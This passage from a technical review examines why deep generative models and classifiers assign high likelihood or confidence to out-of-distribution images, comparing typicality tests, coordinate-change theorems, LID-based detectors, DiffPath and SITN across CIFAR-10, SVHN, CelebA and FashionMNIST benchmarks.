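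Li and colleagues also trained RealNVPs of several sizes on CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution. The models with the worst likelihoods on CelebA were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, AUROC fell as likelihood improved. A flow that gets better at predicting pixels may also assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images.

Convolution seems to strengthen the effect. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional networks with fully connected ones, which have no built-in preference for nearby pixels. The AUROC for distinguishing FashionMNIST from MNIST rose from 15% to 81%, while the model's fit to FashionMNIST worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension. The fully connected model also had fewer layers and some frozen random weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate convolution. Convolution can't be necessary for the effect, because iGPT,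 a transformer, also assigns higher likelihood to simple images.

### The choice of prior

Another possible weakness of VAEs and flows is their prior, the single Gaussian from which they draw z. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that real datasets often form separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers. A flow is continuous and invertible, so it can stretch the Gaussian but can't split it into separate pieces. Some density has to remain in a region connecting the clusters, where there are no data.

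In a two-dimensional experiment, the training data formed two clusters centred 7 units apart, and the unfamiliar points lay midway between them. A flow with a single Gaussian prior gave the training data an average log-likelihood of −3.25 and the unfamiliar points −4.87. With a prior made of two Gaussians, the average for the unfamiliar points fell to −40.11.

The image models were trained on FashionMNIST's trousers and sneakers, using the labels to assign each class its own Gaussian. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits, so a higher number means the model assigns the digits a lower likelihood.

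| Training images | Prior | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers and sneakers | One Gaussian | 1,648 | 1,372 |
| Trousers only | One Gaussian | 1,977 | 1,792 |
| Sneakers only | One Gaussian | 1,578 | 1,595 |
| Trousers and sneakers | Two Gaussians | 2,822 | 2,680 |

Training on one kind of clothing has a much smaller effect than separating the two kinds, so the simpler training data can't explain most of the change. The distance between the Gaussians matters a great deal. In Glow, their centres lie at +50 and −50 on one axis, so a digit that lands halfway between them loses about 50²/2 = 1,250 natural-log units, which is close to the observed rise of 1,308.

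A two-Gaussian prior helps only if unfamiliar images land between the Gaussians. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that it worked less well with four kinds of clothing. For CIFAR-10, they had to narrow the training data to one cluster of similar images from each of two classes. The prior then lowered the VAE's likelihoods for SVHN's images of house numbers but had little effect on Glow, where those images landed close to the training images. A mismatched prior can't be the general cause of high likelihoods for out-of-distribution images, since PixelCNN has no such prior and also assigns them high likelihoods.

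### Removing the shared part

If local features dominate the likelihood and all natural images share them, a detector can subtract their contribution. Zhang and colleagues do this by treating the full model as a product of a local and a non-local model, and scoring images by

log p_full(x) − log p_local(x)

The average BPDs show why the method works, with a score of 0.13 bits per value for CIFAR-10, 0.02 for CelebA and zero for SVHN. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 rises from 11.3% to 96.9% against SVHN and from 60.2% to 94.9% against CelebA, and for FashionMNIST against MNIST from 7.4% to 100.0%. The method needs no extra data, but it was tested only with CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST as training sets, so it is unclear whether it preserves the good results of models trained on SVHN.

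Instead of PNG size, Schirrmeister and colleagues subtract the log-likelihood of the general Glow trained on Tiny Images. With SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, their ratio reaches an AUROC of 100.0%, whereas subtracting PNG size lowers the AUROC from 98.3% to 74.4%. However, the two models need the same architecture. Subtracting a PixelCNN++'s log-likelihood from a Glow's gives an AUROC of only 16.6% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

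A single Glow can also be used to detect out-of-distribution images, through the likelihood contribution of its final scale. Glow processes an image at three scales, and the final one covers 768 of the 3,072 values, arranged on a coarse 4 × 4 grid. Swapping these values between two images swaps the objects they show. The final scale's contribution also depends much more on the training set than the full likelihood does. Between models trained on different datasets, its average correlation is 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood.

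| AUROC in per cent, Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Full likelihood | Final scale only | Ratio to general Glow | Ratio with outlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.8 | 92.9 | 93.9 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 66.8 | 84.5 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 69.3 | 82.8 | 89.2 | 94.1 |

The last column shows results after the CIFAR-10 model is also trained to give Tiny Images a lower likelihood than the general model does. CIFAR-100 comes from the same collection, which probably inflates its 84.5%. Without this outlier training, both methods remain weak on CIFAR-100, which differs from CIFAR-10 only in the kinds of objects shown.

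The variety of the outliers used in training matters. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, but the model still assigned SVHN likelihoods similar to CIFAR-10's. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a Glow with the much broader Tiny Images as outliers, and its full likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 95.5%.

### Flows trained on pretrained features

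A density network can also be trained on features extracted from images rather than pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on 1,792 features from EfficientNet, a classifier already trained on ImageNet.

| Training / unfamiliar images | AUROC on pixels, % | AUROC on features, % |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA / SVHN | 6.3 | 99.99 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 6.0 | 73.3 |
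| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 56.0 | 99.99 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 99.98 |

The same kind of flow that fails on pixels succeeds on EfficientNet features, which supports the view that the input representation matters more than the flow's capacity. But these features carry a lot of outside information, because EfficientNet learned them from labelled photographs of many kinds of object. Kirichenko and colleagues didn't compare the flow with a simpler score on the same features, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from the flow itself. The diffusion model in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* also uses features from a pretrained network, a ResNet-18.

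## Whether an exact density would solve the problem

A network that predicts pixels from their neighbours gives house numbers high likelihood without having trained on any. One view is that the network estimates density poorly, and that a model with the exact density of CIFAR-10's photographs would give house numbers almost no density. Better density estimation would then fix the detector. The other view is that density is the wrong quantity for detecting unfamiliar data, because even an exact density can be higher for such data than for the training data.

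### An exact density with an inverted ranking

The second view is certainly right about some distributions, as the earlier example of two Gaussians with the same centre and different variances showed. Suppose a model has learned the density of its training data, N(0, I) in d dimensions, exactly, and the unfamiliar data follow N(0, 0.81 I), with a standard deviation of 0.9 in each coordinate. The model's log-likelihood is

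log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The squared distance averages d for the training data and 0.81d for the unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar data therefore have the higher average log-likelihood, by ½ · 0.19 · d = 0.095d nats (natural-log units). The scores of individual training points vary around their own average with a standard deviation of √(d/2).

| Dimensions | Lead of the unfamiliar data, nats | Standard deviation of training scores, nats | AUROC of likelihood |
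|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.2 | 37% |
| 3,072 | 292 | 39 | below 0.000001% |

As before, the inversion becomes almost certain in high dimensions, and estimation error plays no part in it.

The two sets are nevertheless easy to tell apart in 3,072 dimensions. Training points lie about 55.4 units from the centre, give or take 0.7, and unfamiliar points about 49.9 units, give or take 0.6. A boundary at 52.5 misclassifies roughly one point in 50,000. The centre has the highest density, 1,536 nats above an average training point, but samples almost never fall near it because the region around it has so little volume. In d dimensions, the volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r^(d−1) while the density falls as exp(−r²/2), and their product peaks close to r = √d.

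### The typical set

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that image models behave in the same way. Their 2018 Glow gave an all-black image a higher density than any other input they tried, yet it never generated one. They concluded that a detector should check whether an input lies in the model's typical set, and reject inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. A sequence of N inputs is in the typical set if

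| −(1/N) Σ log p(x_n) − H | ≤ ε

where H is the model's entropy and ε a small tolerance. For a single point and the Gaussian N(0, σ²I), the condition becomes ½ |d − ‖x‖²/σ²| ≤ ε, which describes a thin shell of radius σ√d. In the example above, the left side is about 292 for unfamiliar points and rarely exceeds 100 for training points.

Nobody can calculate the entropy of a deep model exactly, so the test replaces H with the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set the tolerance, Nalisnick and colleagues drew 50 random batches of M images from 5,000 held-out images, measured how much each batch's average differed from the training average, and took the 99th percentile of those differences. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that the test rejected when it used Glow. The test wrongly rejected at most 2% of familiar batches.

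| Trained on / unfamiliar images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet / SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet / CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |

Batches help because averaging M log-likelihoods divides their standard deviation by √M. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* makes the dependence explicit. If p is the data distribution and q the model, the probability that a familiar batch of s images falls outside the typical set satisfies

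probability · ε² ≤ KL(p ‖ q)² + Var(log q) / s

With a single image (s = 1), there is no averaging to reduce the variance, so the tolerance must be so wide that many unfamiliar images pass. A classifier usually has to handle one image at a time, and a batch test also requires all the images in a batch to come from the same source.

Bomatter and colleagues tested the single-image version on their flow-matching model. Typicality raised the AUROC from 10.5% to 79.0% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but lowered it from 49.6% to 42.1% for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. The Gaussian example makes single-input detection look easier than it is, because real photographs vary far more in likelihood than Gaussian samples do. If the scores on both datasets were normally distributed, an AUROC of 10.5% would put their means about 1.25 combined standard deviations apart, compared with 5.8 in the example. CIFAR-10 contains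 both cluttered scenes and objects on plain backgrounds. In the SVHN comparison, the images with the highest likelihoods came from CIFAR-10, so the typicality score ranked these in-distribution images as the most anomalous.

No batch size helps when two datasets have the same average likelihood. For a Glow trained on CelebA, the average for CIFAR-10 was closer to the training average than the average for held-out faces. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test rejected only 1% of batches of letters from the NotMNIST dataset, whatever their size. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even at 150 images each. The similar likelihoods of the two datasets are enough to explain this last result. The paper instead attributes it to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two have no classes in common.

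### Reordering densities by changing coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) make a broader case against density in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information in an input, so it shouldn't affect whether the input counts as an anomaly, at least for a method with unlimited data and capacity. A perfect classifier is unaffected because it can undo the change and classify as before. Density does change, falling where the new coordinates spread points apart and rising where they push points together.

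A one-dimensional example shows how a change of coordinates can reverse which region has the higher density. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, with density 1.8 on the lower half and 0.2 on the upper half. If we stretch the lower half to nine times its length and compress the upper half to a ninth, the lower half has density 0.2 and the upper half 1.8, but their probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.1.

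Le Lan and Dinh prove that any ranking is achievable. Choose a continuous positive score s(x), bounded away from zero, for a density p that is positive on a convex region. Leave every coordinate of x unchanged except the last, and replace that one with

z_D = ∫₀^(x_D) p(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) dt

The Jacobian determinant of this map is p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by it gives the new density, s(x). If s is constant, all points have the same density. A typicality test then accepts every point, because every log-likelihood equals the average.

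Fixing the distribution in the new coordinates doesn't prevent this. In two or more dimensions, for any familiar point and any anomaly, there is an invertible map that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of the two points. The proof makes the data uniform, rotates a small ball containing both points by an angle that shrinks to zero at the ball's surface, and then restores the original distribution. A flow that turns images into perfect Gaussian noise could therefore still place an anomaly where we would expect a familiar image.

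Ordinary image processing can also shift densities substantially. If pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and then squared, roughly as a camera's brightness curve might do, the density of an image is divided by the product of 2x over all its pixel values x. A dark image with values near 0.25 gains log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits per pixel value, relative to a bright image with values near 0.75. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under the 2018 Glow was only 1.075 bits per pixel value.

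#### How far the result reaches

The theorem shows that the data distribution alone doesn't determine how images rank by density, because the ranking also depends on the coordinates. Anyone who thresholds pixel densities is therefore relying on pixels being suitable coordinates. Flows trained on pretrained features get better results, which is consistent with this. However, the theorem allows for coordinates designed to mislead density models, which nobody uses in training, and it doesn't explain why pixel densities favour simple images in particular.

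The theorem also doesn't fully apply to digital images. PixelCNN assigns a probability to each of a finite number of possible images, and relabelling those images can't change their probabilities. PixelCNN still ranks SVHN above CIFAR-10, so a change of coordinates can't be the cause there. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction doesn't carry over directly to discrete data, but argue that the choice of discretization is arbitrary. For example, rounding brightness more coarsely merges some images and adds their probabilities.

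They illustrate this with an image made of randomly drawn pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread evenly over a cube of colours with sides of 10 levels. About one in a thousand is white, from a cube with sides of one level, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. Black and white have the same density because the black pixels are spread over 1,000 times the volume. A density threshold would therefore reject only the dark grey, which is hard to distinguish from black by eye, and keep the white pixels, which a person would pick out as anomalies.

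Le Lan and Dinh recommend dividing the density by a second, background density. A change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Choosing the background density requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. Thresholding the raw density implicitly assumes that they are uniform over pixel space. A uniform sample of pixel values looks like noise, which is the one kind of unfamiliar image that density models reliably reject.

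### The case for blaming estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, defend the first view. They begin by noting that any detector reduces each input to a score. For practically any score, some other distribution of inputs has exactly the same distribution of scores as the in-distribution data, so the detector can only guess which of the two an input came from.

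Their example takes samples from a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and flips the sign of the second coordinate wherever the two coordinates have opposite signs. All the points then lie in two opposite quadrants, so the change is easy to see on a plot. But flipping a sign doesn't alter a point's distance from the centre, so the points' densities under the original Gaussian are distributed exactly as before. Density and typicality therefore both have an AUROC of 50% for separating the new points from the original samples.

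This rules out a universal detector, but an exact density might still detect house numbers, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that it would. The true CIFAR-10 density can be high on house numbers only if CIFAR-10's distribution could produce them, which means that its support (the region where its density is positive) overlaps with that of SVHN, the house-number dataset. Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to believe that even an infinite sample of CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles would contain no house numbers. If so, an exact density would be zero on SVHN and detection would be perfect. A change of coordinates wouldn't affect this, because zero density remains zero in any coordinates.

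The 2019 typicality paper described the typical set of the trained model and didn't claim that the true density is high on house numbers. Later papers did, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath mainly criticize that claim. They also point out that if a faulty model gives house numbers abnormally high likelihoods, measuring the distance from the usual likelihood will catch them, whatever the true density is. A typicality test can therefore work under either view, so its success doesn't show which one is right.

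#### Consequences of overlapping supports

They conclude from the assumption of overlap that no detector can be perfect. This is true, but the unavoidable error can be very small. The two Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions overlap everywhere, yet the best detector errs on only about one point in 50,000.

Second, an inaccurate model can detect out-of-distribution images better than the exact density does. They treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution, so that its density was exact by definition, and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted worse, at 3.67 BPD against 3.45, but it detected CelebA with an AUROC of 98%, compared with 96% for the exact density. They take this as a reason to doubt the overlap. But if density is the wrong score, we would not expect a more accurate density to always improve detection.

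They also question what is special about the typical set. Consider 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is 3²⁵ or about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads, yet the typical set excludes it. Swapping it in for one of the 75-head sequences gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so small size and high probability can't justify the exclusion. An observer would still have good reason to be suspicious of 100 heads, because a two-headed coin always produces them. But that reason depends on an idea of what else might have produced the data, which the coin's own distribution doesn't contain.

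#### Whether the supports overlap

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath acknowledge that no finite sample can settle whether CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap. Le Lan and Dinh reply that any Gaussian noise in either dataset, however slight, gives every possible image a positive density. But that density can be extremely low, so the overlap need not make house numbers likely. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5 brightness levels and every possible CIFAR-10 photograph differs from a given house number by at least 50 levels in each pixel value. The exact log-density of noisy CIFAR-10 images would then be more than 100,000 nats lower at the house number than at an ordinary noisy photograph.

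Overlap is more plausible for other unfamiliar images. CIFAR-10 could surely include a blurred or low-contrast photograph of a dog, and Bomatter and colleagues found that images degraded in these ways received higher likelihoods than the clean originals. An exact density might therefore reject SVHN but still fail to reject blurred photographs. For smooth images that a dataset could contain but rarely does, the Gaussian example applies better than the argument from disjoint supports.

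#### How small the error can be

Even a small estimation error could cause the problem. In one calculation by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, the true distribution is uniform over a million items, and the unfamiliar distribution covers 10,000 others. If a model moves 1% of its probability onto the unfamiliar items, each becomes about as probable as a familiar one, and moving any more makes the unfamiliar items more probable. With 100 unfamiliar items instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% is enough. A shift this small barely changes the likelihood of familiar data, as with the earlier mixture of two Glows. There are far fewer smooth images than textured ones, so the same could happen with photographs.

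The earlier scores for Glow suggest how extreme the imbalance is. The CIFAR-10 model needs about 7,340 bits to encode an average house number, and a model trained on SVHN needs 6,320. In a simplified case where SVHN consists of at most 2^6320 equally common images and the CIFAR-10 model gives each a probability of 2^−7340, their total probability is at most 2^−1020. Glow would then almost never generate a house number, even though it ranks house numbers above its own training images.

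### High density on thin regions

Kamkari and colleagues give this imbalance a geometric form. Their example is a model of three-dimensional data that mixes two Gaussians, far apart. One has almost all the weight, 1 − δ, and is shaped like a flat sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The other has a tiny weight δ and is shaped like a thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in two. A Gaussian's peak density is proportional to its weight divided by the product of its standard deviations, so

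peak density of thread / peak density of sheet ≈ δσ / ε

With σ = 1, δ = one millionth and ε = one billionth, the thread is 1,000 times as dense as the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from the thread.

The local intrinsic dimension (LID) of a point is the number of directions in which the model spreads out around it, here 2 on the sheet and 1 on the thread. Dividing probability by density gives an effective volume, which in this example is proportional to ε³(σ/ε)^LID. A region with a low LID therefore has a small volume, so it can have high density and almost no probability. This also explains why the failure occurs on data with a lower intrinsic dimension than the training set, and not the reverse. If a model gave high density to data with a higher intrinsic dimension, those data would occupy so much volume that the model would often generate them.

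The geometry explains how such a failure is possible, but not why the thin regions of high density would contain real images of house numbers. To explain this, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the local pixel features that natural images share.

Their detector accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its LID are high. For a flow, they estimate LID by counting the singular values above a threshold in the Jacobian of the map from noise to image. These values measure how far the image moves when the noise changes in different directions. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and count the directions in which the estimated scores point, since these lead back towards the thin region. The LID is the number of pixel values minus that count. They set the thresholds for singular values using training images only. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, with the training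 set first in each pair.

| Datasets | Flow, likelihood | Flow, likelihood and LID | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, likelihood and LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 7.3 | 95.1 | 24.0 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 6.3 | 93.6 | 6.4 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 39.1 | 65.5 | 36.0 | 64.8 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

The combined figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. A detector with two thresholds can reach the same false-alarm rate in many ways, and Kamkari and colleagues report the best combination for each pair of datasets. A user who has no unfamiliar images couldn't tell which combination is best. Adding LID also can't lower the AUROC under this procedure, because one option is always to ignore LID, which explains the unchanged figures in the last row. The large gains in the first two rows are still informative,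 since the freedom to choose thresholds is unlikely by itself to raise the AUROC from 6% to 94%. Bomatter and colleagues also object that the method needs the full Jacobian, which takes too much computation for modern flow-matching models.

#### Likelihoods of a model's own samples

Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that CIFAR-10 and SVHN probably don't overlap, but they don't accept that poor fit is the cause. They point out that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave its own samples markedly lower likelihoods than MNIST digits. The ranking was inverted even though a model's density is exact for the data it generates.

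This repeats the Gaussian example with a real image model, and it shows that an exact density can fail for a distribution that looks much like FashionMNIST. It doesn't show that the true density of FashionMNIST would fail, because the flow assigns density to digits, where the true distribution may have none. Both papers describe a model that is accurate on nearly all of its probability but wrong on a region with too little probability to affect its samples. They differ mainly in whether to call that a poor fit.

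### Better fit and worse detection

Poor fit does not appear to be the only problem, since making a density fit less well can improve detection. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class to the features of a ResNet-50 classifier, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix. At each step, the model fitted familiar features less well and detected unfamiliar images better. Their results with RealNVP and Diffusion Transformer on images also showed that a model that generates better images does not necessarily detect unfamiliar ones better.

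They explain this with Bayes' rule. A detector should estimate the probability that an input is OOD, which is proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

A density model estimates only the density of familiar data, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The ratio can take any value until someone specifies the numerator, the density of unfamiliar data. In a one-dimensional example, familiar data follow N(0, 1), unfamiliar data follow N(2, 1), and the model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean μ. The exact model, μ = 0, has an AUROC of about 86%, because it also rejects familiar points far to the left, where unfamiliar data almost never occur. Moving μ towards minus infinity makes the fit arbitrarily bad but raises the AUROC towards 92%, the best possible. The model then ranks larger values as more suspicious, which is correct for these unfamiliar data. If the unfamiliar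 data were centred on −2 instead, the same ranking would usually make them look less suspicious than familiar data.

The ResNet-50 experiment shows that held-out likelihood is an unreliable guide for choosing a detector, but it can't show how an exact density would perform, because none of the feature densities it used was exact. Li and colleagues think typicality is closer to what a detector needs than density, but they note that different definitions of typicality give very different results and that choosing between them can be arbitrary.

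### Scores other than density

Several methods keep the density model but score images differently. DoSE, from *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measures how common an image's likelihood is among the training images rather than how high it is. It does the same with other statistics, which for a flow are the Gaussian log-density of the noise vector z and the log-determinant. DoSE fits a one-dimensional kernel density estimate to each statistic over the training set and adds up the log-densities, so an unusual value of any statistic lowers the image's score.

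Whether a point looks atypical depends on the statistic used to test it. In a standard Gaussian with 100 dimensions, samples lie about 10 units from the centre, so a test based on that distance would flag the centre as atypical. A test based only on the first coordinate would not, because the centre's first coordinate is zero, the most typical value.

Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, measure the path along which a diffusion model turns an image into noise. When they used the likelihood from their CIFAR-10 model to distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN, the AUROC was 9.1%. They then used a model trained only on ImageNet and scored each image by how common its path's curvature was among CIFAR-10's training images. This score had an AUROC of 96.5%. Their method, DiffPath, doesn't need a new diffusion model for each training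 set.

As described earlier, DiffPath had a near-perfect AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, but its AUROC fell to chance when they shrank the CelebA images instead.

#### Testing the noise vector

Signal in the Noise (SITN), the detector that Bomatter and colleagues introduced in 2026, ignores the likelihood altogether. A perfectly trained flow maps familiar images to standard Gaussian noise. The 3,072 entries of one image's noise vector should then look like 3,072 independent draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian, which makes a statistical test possible with a single image. SITN runs two such tests:

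- The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted entries with the values expected from a Gaussian, and detects a wrong mean, spread or shape.
- The second statistic divides the standard deviation of the vector's power spectrum by its mean. The ratio is 1 for independent noise and rises when the entries form patterns.

SITN converts each result into a percentile among held-out familiar images and uses the larger percentile as its score. A user can therefore fix the false-alarm rate without any unfamiliar images. The table compares SITN with likelihood, typicality and DoSE on the same flow-matching models. It gives single-image AUROCs in per cent, with the training set listed first. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces to avoid the resizing artefact.

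| Datasets | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 10.5 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 49.6 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 67.1 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 72.8 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 91.0 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 17.9 | 65.6 | 77.6 | 98.6 |

On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of synthetic damage, SITN averaged 85%, DoSE 78%, typicality 69% and likelihood 59%. SITN's lowest score was 60%, for altered contrast, where typicality and DoSE did better.

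In an older test, Nalisnick and colleagues used only the noise vector's length, checking whether Glow's z lay close to the shell of radius √d. Even with batches of 25 images, the test rejected only 35% of SVHN batches for a model trained on CIFAR-10. The two tests used different flows, so the comparison is loose, but an unfamiliar image can evidently produce noise of about the right length that still contains visible patterns.

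SITN also reveals an estimation error. Images with large plain backgrounds, including some from CIFAR-10 itself, keep recognizable flat patches in their noise vectors. An exact flow would leave such patches in only a negligible share of familiar images. Bomatter and colleagues suspect the network architecture is the cause. Some of SITN's success may depend on such imperfections, because an exact flow need not turn an unfamiliar image into odd-looking noise. Under Le Lan and Dinh's second theorem, a flow can map every familiar image and a given anomaly to proper noise.

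Measuring more than one number can also improve detection with models whose likelihoods can be computed exactly. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use probabilistic circuits, which build a joint distribution out of sums and products of simpler ones. They record the likelihoods of many subsets of the variables and compare their averages over a batch with the values the circuit predicts. On tabular data and MNIST, this comparison detected unfamiliar batches better than the overall likelihood or typicality did. Two different distributions can have the same averages, so this test also can't detect every difference.

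## Why classifiers are confident on unfamiliar images

A network trained on animals and vehicles can label a house number with high confidence because of what class probabilities measure and how networks extend them to inputs unlike the training data. Glow's faulty likelihoods can't be the cause, because an ordinary classifier never computes the density p(x).

### What class probabilities leave out

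Class probabilities depend only on how the classes compare for a given image, because any factor shared by all the class densities, however small, cancels in Bayes' rule. A classifier can therefore be confident about an image that is extremely unlikely under all ten classes, if one class fits it far better than the rest.

Even an exact classifier can therefore be more confident far from the data than near it. Suppose two equally common classes follow the one-dimensional Gaussians N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1). The exact probability of the right-hand class is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). This is 88% at x = 1, the centre of that class, and 99.995% at x = 5, although the density of the data is about 3,400 times lower there. The 99.995% is correct on the assumption that the point belongs to one of the two classes, and is misleading only when that assumption may be false.

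Real networks aren't exact, and cross-entropy training constrains them only at the training images, because the loss is an average over those images. Two networks that agree on every training image have the same loss, even if one classifies images of house numbers with 99% confidence and the other with 10%. On the training images, the loss approaches zero only as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 100%, so training favors large gaps between logits.

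Softmax must also divide a total probability of 1 among the known classes. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%, which occurs only when all the logits are equal. If one logit exceeds nine equal rivals by 5, the confidence is 94%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many high-confidence predictions to the rapid growth of softmax's exponential function, which turns small differences in logits into large differences in probability.

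*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests plant-disease classifiers, replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so all the probabilities can be low at once. But every training image belongs to one of the classes, so ordinary training includes no example on which all the outputs should be low.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in one large family of networks, confidence approaches 100% along almost every direction away from the origin. The family includes most convolutional classifiers of the time. Their hidden units use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The proof has three steps:

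1. As long as the same units output zero, the network only multiplies and adds constants, so its logits are f(x) = Vx + a for some matrix V and vector a. The possible patterns of active units divide the input space into finitely many convex regions, each with its own V and a.
2. Take an input x and scale it up to αx, with α growing. The points αx form a ray, which cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them.
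3. In that last region, logit k equals α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. The gaps between logits now grow in proportion to α, so softmax gives the class with the largest v_k · x a probability that approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no region's matrix has two identical rows, because identical rows could keep two logits tied however far the input is scaled. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

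For example, suppose there are two classes and the difference between their logits grows by 0.1 per unit of distance. The confidence rises from 0.73 at a distance of 10 to 0.993 at 50 and 0.99995 at 100, even though the input has not become more typical of the predicted class.

Whether a classifier is confident far from its training data depends on its architecture. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of functions that peak at the training points and decay with distance. Far from all of these points, the logits approach zero, so each of the K class probabilities approaches 1/K. Hein and colleagues also prove this and give an explicit distance beyond which the probabilities must be nearly uniform.

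They tested the theorem by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%, which it did for every image. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10.

However, noise multiplied by 8.1 isn't a valid image, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. Every 32 × 32 colour image is therefore within √3072, or about 55, units of the all-black image, whether it shows a house number or an animal. The theorem describes confidence only in the limit of infinite distance, not on any particular image inside these bounds, so it doesn't by itself explain why a classifier is confident on natural images.

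### Features that unfamiliar images share

A better explanation for natural images is that a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog. In one of their experiments, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks computed much the same features for dogs as for cats, because its task didn't require it to tell them apart.

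More training data helps, but slowly. Li and colleagues used features from a large DINOv2 model, pretrained on internet-scale data, to train a linear classifier to separate ImageNet images from images of other classes. Even with labelled examples of both groups, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detectors built on classifiers do well when the training set is as varied as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but less well when it covers a single domain such as medical imaging.

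Hein and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps separate the effect of missing training examples from the effect of shared features. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on batches in which half the images were smoothed noise, and penalized it for high confidence on the noise. The table gives mean confidence in per cent.

| Images | Ordinary training | Training with noise images |
|---|---|---|
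| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9 | 94.6 |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | 80.0 | 32.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 76.1 |

The error rate on CIFAR-10 stayed at 8.87%, so the same architecture can give low confidence on noise, and even on most house numbers, when the loss rewards low confidence. Training on noise did not change the network's confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs share far more features with CIFAR-10's.

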